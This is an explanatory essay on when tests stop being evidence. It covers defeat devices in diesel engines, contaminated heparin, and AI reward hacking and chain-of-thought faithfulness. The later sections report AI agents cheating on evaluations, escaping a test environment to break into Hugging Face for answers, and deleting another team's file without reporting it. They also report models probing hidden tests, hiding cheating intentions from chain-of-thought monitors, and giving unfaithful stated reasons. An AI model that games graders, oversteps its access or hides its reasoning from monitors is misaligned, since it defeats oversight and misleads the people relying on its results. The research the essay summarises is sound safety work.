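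To support aviation's standard of one failure in a billion hours after 100,000 failure-free hours of testing, an expert would need to be 99.97% sure that the software was faultless. A company's past successes can hardly justify that much confidence. By a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, someone who starts with no opinion and sees a method succeed in all of n projects should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%. Reaching 99.97% would take about 3,700 comparable projects without a failure, and the company would have to know that each had produced faultless software.

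The records that could support a prior are also poor. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that the industry still didn't collect basic evidence, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. This seems to me a stronger objection than the subjectivity of priors, because companies could start collecting this evidence.

Refusing to choose a prior doesn't avoid the problem. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that the standard priors for expressing ignorance disagree when no failures have been observed. After 1,000 clean tests, two common ones give chances of about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 that the next test fails. The paper recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative", because deliberately pessimistic figures can lead to bad decisions later.

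No expert could honestly claim that a language model has much chance of being perfect. At most, an expert might be 90% confident that it fails no more than once in 10,000 tasks. However many tests the model then passes, the conservative estimate of its failure rate never falls below 1 in 10,000, because a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 is consistent with the expert's claim. The rule of three, which doesn't use the expert's opinion, would give a bound of 1 in 100,000 after 300,000 tests without a failure.

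## What happens when the thing tested is built to pass the test?

Diesel engine makers have twice passed American pollution tests with software that ran the engine one way in the laboratory and another way on the road. Calculating reliability from a run of tests without failures assumes that the product behaves the same way in testing as in use. These engines didn't, so no number of passes could have shown how much they polluted on the road.

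### Truck engines in the 1990s

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that help form smog. Injecting the fuel slightly earlier makes an engine more efficient but also makes the fuel burn hotter, which produces more NOx. By the 1990s, computers on truck engines could adjust this timing from moment to moment.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested the engines in a laboratory on a fixed cycle that resembled city driving. The cycle did not include steady-speed driving, which long-distance trucks do for hours. Manufacturers programmed their engines to keep NOx low in conditions like those of the test and to switch to the more efficient timing on the highway.

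According to the EPA, seven companies sold 1.3 million of these engines, which emitted up to three times the NOx limit. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, put the excess emissions at more than a million tons and report that they may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths.

The companies settled in 1998 for $83.4 million in penalties and more than $1 billion in total spending, but denied breaking the law. They argued that the numerical limits applied only in the conditions the test represented. Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak are sympathetic to this view in *Regulating by Litigation* (2004). Caterpillar, one of the seven companies, helped pay for their research, but their paper does show that the line between tuning and cheating was unclear. In a 1972 memo, the EPA had noted that even a carburettor changes how an engine runs as conditions change.

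Morriss and colleagues also list warnings that reached the agency from 1991 on. One came from a programmer who said he had been hired to write such software for Detroit Diesel. EPA officials maintained that they had discovered the problem only in 1997.

### Volkswagen

The truck case helped expose the next one. As part of the settlement, the manufacturers paid West Virginia University to work on equipment that could measure a truck's exhaust on the road. On-road emissions standards for trucks followed, but cars still only had to pass laboratory tests.

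In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, asked for road tests of diesel cars sold in the United States. It wanted to show European lawmakers that low NOx emissions were feasible, according to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), a university engine research centre.

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues drove three cars through Californian cities, highways and hills with measuring equipment on board. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third mostly kept to the limit but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly rural roads. The two worst cars, both Volkswagens, emitted about half the limit or less when they went through the official test cycle in a state laboratory.

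Some difference between road and laboratory emissions is normal. In WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017), Carder says that road emissions three or four times the laboratory level would not be surprising. Emissions 35 times the laboratory level needed another explanation.

Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and offered a recall, but California's regulators retested the cars and still found too much NOx. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the company admitted in September 2015 that the cars had a second engine calibration meant to run only during certification tests. The software recognised a test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which stays still while a car runs on laboratory rollers.

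In *The Law of the Test* (2017), their full study of the two scandals, Coglianese and Nash conclude that performance standards almost invite this behaviour, because a firm that is free to choose its method can choose one that passes the test but defeats its purpose. They want regulators to keep such standards but continue looking for evasion after a product passes. They also argue that the EPA's experience with trucks could have led it to anticipate Volkswagen's deception.

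A simple design standard would not have stopped Volkswagen either. The cars had the pollution controls an inspector would have looked for, but the software made those controls less effective outside the test.

### Heparin

Contaminated heparin passed the standard American strength test in 2007 and 2008 because the test measured how much a sample delayed clotting in sheep plasma. Manufacturers extract heparin from pig intestines, much of it in China. Oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a modified substance that is much cheaper to make, also delays clotting, so heparin diluted with it could pass.

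In January 2008, a children's hospital in St. Louis reported severe allergic reactions among its dialysis patients, and investigators traced them to heparin sold by Baxter. Chemists examined the suspect batches with nuclear magnetic resonance, which shows how the atoms in a sample are arranged, and found signals that pure heparin doesn't produce. Guerrini and colleagues identified the contaminant in *Nature Biotechnology* that spring. The FDA counted 81 deaths that might have been connected to the heparin but could not establish that it caused each one.

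Nobody has publicly established who added the contaminant, but the difference in price suggests a motive. The FDA had never inspected the Chinese factory that supplied Baxter's ingredient, although the contaminant may have entered the supply chain earlier.

In June 2008 the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for testing medicines, added two tests that identify heparin by its chemical make-up. In 2009 it replaced the sheep plasma test with one that measures the reaction through which heparin prevents clotting. The contaminant works mainly through a different reaction, so it no longer adds to a batch's measured strength.

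### Why a pass stops being evidence

A pass is evidence that a product is good only if good products pass more often than bad ones. Suppose half the products that reach a regulator are good, and the test passes 95% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Of every 100 products that pass, 95 are good. Now suppose the makers of bad products learn what the test measures, and 80% of their products pass. Good products still pass 95% of the time, but only about 54 of every 100 products that pass are now good. Repeating the test won't help if the bad products pass by a trick that works every time.

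Deliberate deceit is one cause. Volkswagen wrote software to mislead regulators, and whoever diluted the heparin presumably knew that buyers would test it.

Teaching to the test can have the same effect without anyone lying. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* mentions schools that teach pupils strategies for scoring well instead of deeper knowledge. By their own account, the truck makers did something similar when they designed engines for the only conditions where they thought the limits applied.

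Selection can make passing a test unreliable evidence of quality even when nobody tries to cheat. Suppose a company generates 1,000 programs, of which 5 do the job and 20 others pass only because the test has a flaw. If the company keeps everything that passes, 80% of the programs it keeps don't do the job. The search procedure that kept the fake compiler worked this way.

A court deciding on a punishment needs to know whether a product passed its test because of dishonesty or selection. Someone who only wants to know whether the product works has the same problem in either case, and looking for dishonest people won't solve it if selection was the cause.

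### How training rewards passing

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

Suppose 1% of a model's attempts exploit a flaw in the grader and always pass, while the other 99% are honest and pass half the time. If each round of training makes the model's attempts resemble the passes from the round before, the ratio of exploits to honest attempts doubles every round. After seven rounds, exploits are in the majority. Real training is more gradual and complicated, but it also favours exploits because they pass more often.

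A prominent case of such reward hacking occurred in July 2026. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

Training may also teach a model to aim for the grader's approval in general, rather than just a few tricks that happen to work. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the right thing, such a model behaves identically to one that aims to do what its developers intend.

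Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

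The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Copy that believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Copy that believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

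The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted, even though OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the opposite each time. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Their preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, which suggests training had affected their attitude to the grader in particular.

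To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of another model to please a known party, and the method identified that party correctly. The invented documents may still have had side effects. Both sets made the early version of o3 break its promise less often than before, perhaps because both discussed honesty so much. The result also comes from unreleased versions of an older model, so it is better evidence of what this kind of training can do than of how current products behave.

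### How often do current agents cheat?

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. Researchers gave agents 25 scenarios and recorded the share of runs in which the agent cheated. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes a scenario in which the user asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

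| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be caused by the method alone, but small differences mean little. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, so a single unusual scenario could account for the whole difference between Astra and Fable. The scores also can't be used as rates of cheating in ordinary work, because those rates depend on how often a user's tasks offer a similar opportunity to cheat.

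Cheating was more common in two sets of cybersecurity tests from July 2026. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating, and that most did not admit it when asked. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 tasks each. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. Looking up a published solution, for example, counted as cheating. A strict warning cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test equipment.

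Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions told agents to report a problem they could not complete as specified and forbade writing code for specific tests, so an agent could pass only by breaking that rule.

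When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. The record marked code as "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The first agents to cheat had no example to follow. When Vaid told agents working alone that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated.

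Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that saw it cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission. A cheat also shows other agents how to pass, which would explain why they copied even rejected ones.

About 80% of the agents behind these percentages were GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

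Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so any of these figures may understate what the same models do in use.

### Hidden and varied tests

The simplest remedy is to keep the test secret. Hidden tests exposed the fake compiler, Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, and Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests the agents can't see.

Keeping a test secret prevents outsiders from checking whether it is fair. Repeated use also makes the test less secret. If a developer can submit 20 versions and learn whether each one passed, the results can distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰). Agents may look for such information themselves. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions to find out what the hidden tests were.

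Varying the test makes it harder to prepare for. After the Volkswagen case, the EPA added evaluations to look for software that defeats its tests, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. But a variation helps only if it changes something the product relies on to pass. A car that checks its steering wheel might still detect a test that runs a new sequence of speeds on the same laboratory rollers, and the contaminated heparin would still have passed a secret version of the sheep plasma test. Code review varies the test more thoroughly because a maintainer can object to anything. METR's maintainers objected to many changes that had passed their tests.

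Training a model on more varied tasks is a less promising version of the same idea. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not fix a model that follows its grader, because a model that predicts the grader well will score just as highly on the new tasks and training will have nothing to correct.

### Measurement in use

Manufacturers can't cheat a measurement of the outcome itself as easily as they can cheat a laboratory test. Measuring a product in use can also be cheap. The study that exposed Volkswagen cost about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

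Turning such measurements into a rule is harder. Hills, weather and traffic affect emissions, so regulators must allow for them, and the allowances weaken the limit. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Truck Loopholes 101* gives the example of a truck engine with a laboratory limit of 20 milligrams of NOx per unit of work. With an allowance of 50% for road conditions and another 10% for measurement error, the EPA could act only if the engine emitted well over 30 milligrams.

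Measuring a product in use also begins after people have started to rely on it. Volkswagen had been selling the cars for years when the researchers tested them, and patients had already reacted to the heparin.

For AI agents, nobody has an equivalent of the exhaust sensor. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, 217 of which an AI classifier labelled as reward hacking. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks they came from, so they can't show how often agents reward hack. They also leave out every cheat the user didn't notice, and successful reward hacking is hard to notice because the result looks like a pass.

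### Inspection of internals

Inspectors can also look inside the product. Chemists solved the heparin case this way, and anyone able to read Volkswagen's engine software could in principle have found the second calibration without a road test. The EPA would have needed access to the code for every model of car, and people who could understand it.

A language model is harder to read, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers rather than written instructions. Researchers can train a probe, a simple program that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity. Vaid built one for a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to detect when it was processing a statement that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for being told that cheating was allowed, the model scored 0.49 when the text included a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 when the same cheat had no label.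 That fits the idea that acceptance works as permission, but the margins of error overlap.

Developers have better access to their own models. Højmark and colleagues describe work at Anthropic in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the task nor the model had mentioned one. When researchers suppressed the internal pattern associated with the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training score fell. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the pattern influenced what the model did.

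A model can be aware of a grader without cheating, though, and a probe detects only the pattern it was trained to find. Outsiders can't repeat the work on a closed model unless the developer gives them access. A probe can also become one more test to pass. If a developer trains a model until the probe no longer detects anything, the developer can't tell from the probe whether the model has stopped cheating or now represents cheating in a form the probe misses.

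## Do stated reasons show how a decision was really made?

People often give reasons that had little to do with their choices, and language models often explain their answers without mentioning hints that changed them. A false reason can also look adequate on paper, as the stated reason for the census question did until emails and testimony came out. Stated reasons are still useful, mainly because readers can check them for mistakes.

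### What people know about their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by at a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

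In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", which hinted at the brand Tide, and later had to name a detergent. On average, pairs like this doubled the share of students who gave the hinted answer, from 10% to 20%. Students explained that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of the students could remember them.

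Any of these students may have been right about why they said Tide. If 10% would have said Tide anyway, the word pair made no difference to about half of those who said it, and nobody can tell which half. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the influence they introduced may not have been the most important one, and that some shoppers may have denied it to avoid looking foolish.

In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson concluded that people explain their own thinking by guessing at a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, rather than by observing it. In one experiment, students read a scene from a novel with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving they found the scene. But 86% of those who had read it said it made the scene more moving, and students who hadn't read it predicted the same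 effect.

More recent evidence suggests that people can often report how they made a choice fairly accurately. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. Participants then reported how much each attribute had counted, and the researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Outsiders who saw all of a participant's choices were less accurate, so participants were not just inferring their reasons from what they had chosen. About half of the participants in the studies of homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations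 stayed high without them.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) suggests one way to reconcile these results, arguing that the usual reading of the stocking study confuses the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper could accurately remember comparing the knit of each pair and still not know that she tended to favour the last one. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues, participants saw the attributes on the screen and only had to say how much each had counted. People therefore seem fairly good at reporting how they weighed the things they noticed, but poor at reporting influences they didn't notice. An inspector most needs to find those unnoticed influences, because a judge who knows that a defendant's accent irritates him can at least try to discount it.

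### Reviewers who know how it turned out

Knowing how a decision turned out also biases inspectors' judgment of it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave undergraduates descriptions of decisions and their outcomes. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. Students rated that decision more highly when they read that the operation had succeeded than when they read that the man had died.

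In another case, a man gave up a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, although the gamble was worth $240 on average either way.

An outcome can be fair evidence about a decision if the person judging it doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. That can't explain these ratings, because the students understood that they had all the relevant information. The first of the five experiments had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and found the same bias.

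A reviewer who knows how a case ended may condemn a sound decision because the patient died, or miss a bad one because the patient recovered by luck. Hospitals could reduce this bias by having reviewers judge the decision from the patient's file as it stood at the time, before they learn what happened.

### Accountability for process and for outcome

Outcome bias seems to be a reason to judge people on how they decide, and early experiments supported this. In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw had students choose which of a company's products should get more marketing money, told them the choice had done badly and asked them to allocate further funds. Students who expected to be judged on how they made their decisions put less money into the failing product than those who expected to be judged on the results.

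Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability improves thinking only under particular conditions. People think most carefully when they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know and that cares about both accuracy and how they decided. If they know what the audience thinks, they tend to move towards that view. If they have already committed themselves, they mostly look for ways to defend what they did.

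In later experiments, process accountability had an advantage only on some tasks. Bart de Langhe and colleagues (2011) asked people to make predictions from several clues. Those who had to justify their process did better when each clue added to the total, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on another. People can explain a sum more easily than a pattern, and having to explain seems to help only with thinking that people can put into words.

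In the largest test of outcome and process accountability, reported in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament on world events. Forecasters accountable for their accuracy made more accurate forecasts than those accountable for thinking in the right way, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters accountable for process wrote explanations that were more useful to other people. Those accountable for both were more accurate than the process group and better at sharing knowledge than the outcome group.

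Forecasters in a tournament answer many questions and soon learn the answers, so luck averages out and they can correct their mistakes. The students in the marketing experiment made one decision and got one piece of bad news. Outcome accountability probably works best for people in the forecasters' position, while someone who approves a nuclear plant may never get enough results to learn from. Process accountability also needs a capable reviewer. Supervisors who had watched young doctors for years still gave milestone ratings that predicted none of the hospital outcomes.

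### What a model's chain of thought leaves out

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers can't judge this from the text alone, so they usually plant an influence and see whether the text mentions it:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
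3. If the model now answers C, they count the hint as having influenced it.
4. They check whether the chain of thought admits that the model used the hint.

If a hint changes 50 answers and the text admits it in 20 cases, the faithfulness rate is 40%.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one, they gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. Such biases reduced the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

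Models trained to reason at length before answering do better, but not reliably. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted using hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models whose developers let anyone download them, using 498 questions. Rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not clearly more faithful. They also varied by type of hint:

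| What the hint told the model | Answers it changed | Share in which the model admitted it |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Hidden data about the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

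The models mentioned the hint more often when it was a stolen answer than when it was an expert's opinion or their own past choice. Some of this difference may be due to chance. A model that is unsure of a question may switch to the hinted option without being influenced by the hint, and its explanation then has no influence to report. These chance switches make up a larger share of all switches when a hint changes few answers, as the reminder of an earlier conversation did.

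The results also depend heavily on how the text is judged. The table uses one language model, which judged whether the answer depended on the hint. A second method, which in many cases accepted a mention of the hint, raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6% and the rate for the professor's opinion from 53.9% to 97.3%. Young also got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. No single percentage can therefore describe how faithful a model is, and none of the models in these studies is among today's strongest.

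Users often see less of a model's reasoning than the researchers did. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the 12 models' chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of their final answers did. Young interprets this gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the instructions told the models to pick one option, which left little need for explanation.

Another test of faithfulness is whether a model's answer depends on the steps it writes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that general-purpose models needed fewer than 18% of their written steps to reach their answers. On school mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 54% and OpenAI's o4-mini 88%. An unnecessary step isn't necessarily false, because it may just repeat another step.

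People show a similar pattern. Someone asked for 3 × 4 knows the answer before writing anything, while someone who works out 347 × 862 on paper needs the intermediate figures. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which models' reasoning tended to be faithful when they needed it to perform well, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) argues that a task's difficulty influences whether the written reasoning affects the answer. Copying a hinted answer requires no written reasoning. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes research by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which, before a model had written anything, probes of its internal activity predicted whether it would use a hint, and did so as accurately as a language model that read the whole chain of thought.

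Hint tests may show chains of thought at their least informative, because a complicated plan to cheat is harder to carry out without writing any of it down.

### Two routes to the same risk score

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, give an example in which reading the reasons would expose a mistake that a correct answer hides. A 58-year-old man has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. His doctor needs a risk score to decide whether to prescribe a blood thinner. The score gives one point each for high blood pressure, diabetes, heart failure, disease of the blood vessels, being female and being 65 to 74, and two points each for an earlier stroke and for being over 75. His notes record that he has high blood pressure and diabetes but none of the other conditions, so his score is 2 and he should get the drug.

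Two models answer 2. One goes through the rules in turn and takes each fact from the notes. The other mixes up the patient's age with his weight and a laboratory value, skips one of the age rules and runs two other rules together. It also overlooks the note about blood pressure and instead infers high blood pressure from his creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. His level is 1.4 milligrams per decilitre, which is somewhat high.

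If the same man's creatinine were a normal 0.9, the second model would not add the blood pressure point. His score would be 1, and he might not get a drug he needs. A patient with damaged kidneys and normal blood pressure could wrongly get a point.

Huang and colleagues argue that checking outputs alone can't catch this. That is true for this patient, but a test set with enough variety would include people with high blood pressure and normal creatinine, and the second model would get them wrong. The example also assumes that the written reasoning produced the score. The model might have taken the blood pressure from the notes and written a bad explanation afterwards.

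A reviewer can test whether the model relied on the creatinine value, as its stated reason claims, by changing that value and running the model again. If the score drops, the stated reason was real and the model is unsafe. If it doesn't, the explanation was wrong, but the model may still be usable. In both cases, the reviewer used the written reason to choose this test from many possible ones.

### Does visible reasoning make people trust wrong answers?

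Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw a different kind of explanation.

| What people saw besides the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
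|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of it | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the chain of thought accepted more correct answers than people who didn't, and about as many wrong ones. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Showing people arguments for and against an answer looks more useful, but each figure is based on about 100 judgments, so a 7-point difference could easily be due to chance.

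Participants also rated how well each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided argument was rated highest, with 83% of ratings favourable, and the chain of thought lowest, with 56.5%. A different model had written the argument afterwards, so it could have matched the AI's actual reasoning only by coincidence.

Other research finds that explanations affect trust more reliably than judgment. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), developers' average trust in an AI reviewer was 3.99 out of 5 with full explanations and 3.41 with few or none. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that explanations can make people rely more on AI without improving the decisions they make with it.

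Three papers from November 2026 examine when people defer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with an assistant told to argue for a particular answer. Some assistants were always right and others always wrong. After four conversations, the researchers measured how often the assistant persuaded participants in a fifth. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. Conversations also persuaded people much more than simply stating the answer.

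People in this experiment could not tell good arguments from bad ones well enough to learn whom to trust without seeing results. That is a serious problem if non-experts are to inspect a process, although the researchers had chosen questions that people often get wrong.

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied everyday dilemmas with no correct answer, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Each of 121 participants could choose one of three AI advisors or none. The most popular advisor, with 40% of choices, appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. For new tasks, preferences shifted towards an advisor that shared both the participant's reasons and decisions. The share who wanted no advisor rose from 12% when the AI would only give advice to 38% when it would act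 for them.

In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue, without running an experiment, that a chain of thought makes a system look like something that reasons, and that people then defer to it if they also believe it is more expert than they are. They would discourage developers from showing users a model's reasons, and would base trust on clinical studies, as doctors do with drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. Withholding the reasons goes too far when users can check them, as a doctor can who knows how to calculate the risk score.

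### Rewarding the steps or the answer

Developers can train a model to reason by rewarding only correct final answers (outcome supervision) or by rewarding each correct step (process supervision). Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two on school mathematics problems in 2022. Both methods produced similar numbers of wrong answers, and outcome supervision needed much less human labelling. But getting the steps right required feedback on the steps, or an automatic grader that imitated such feedback. In their best results, the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%.

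In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a grader on about 800,000 human judgments of individual solution steps. The grader then picked the most promising of many attempts at each of a set of harder mathematics problems. It chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a grader trained only on final answers.

Rewarding answers has nevertheless produced much of the later progress, because a computer can check millions of answers without human help. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that this kind of training raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to over 70%. The company had also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, but found steps hard to define and to judge automatically, and models learned to exploit the grader.

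These comparisons measure whether the steps are correct, not whether they caused the answer. The evidence that written steps cause answers is mixed. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* found that answers depended most on the written steps in some models, and credits reinforcement learning for this. But when Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for giving the answers that planted hints pointed to, it learned to use the hints almost every time. In most of their tests, it mentioned the hints in under 2% of cases, although the researchers had not rewarded it for hiding them.

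Stated reasons can become less informative when they are rewarded for looking good. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another's chain of thought for signs of cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% when it could see only the other model's actions. The researchers then penalised the second model in training whenever the monitor found an intention to cheat. That model kept cheating but stopped writing down that it meant to. Lerner and Tetlock found that people who know what their audience wants to hear adapt in much the same way.

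A step in a calculation is easier to reward safely because it is either right or wrong, however it sounds. Developers could also reward faithfulness directly, but they would have to choose a measure of it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that improvements on one measure may not carry over to another.

### Checking reasons without believing them

Some systems avoid the problem because they record the actual rule that produced each decision. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches a person's genetic variants for potentially harmful ones. The program applies a list of rules in order, and the first rule that fits decides the result. In the paper's example, the program passes over rules that would discard common or known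 harmless variants, then selects the variant under a rule about inheritance, which is the whole reason for the selection. Few of the tasks people give to language models can be reduced to such a list.

A reader can often check a reason without knowing whether it caused the decision. For example, a reader can check that each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones without knowing how the mathematician found it. A judge may have made up her mind before writing her judgment, but an appeal court can still see that it relies on a repealed law. Similarly, if a model's explanation mistakes a patient's weight for his age, a reader can spot the error without knowing whether it affected the model's decision.

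Such checks can find errors in an explanation but not omissions. No reader could have learned from the shoppers' reasons that the position of the stockings mattered. Nisbett and Wilson learned it by comparing how often people chose each position, and researchers detect the influence of unmentioned hints by asking the same question with and without them. An institution that suspects an unstated influence, such as an applicant's name, has to vary it and see whether the decision changes.

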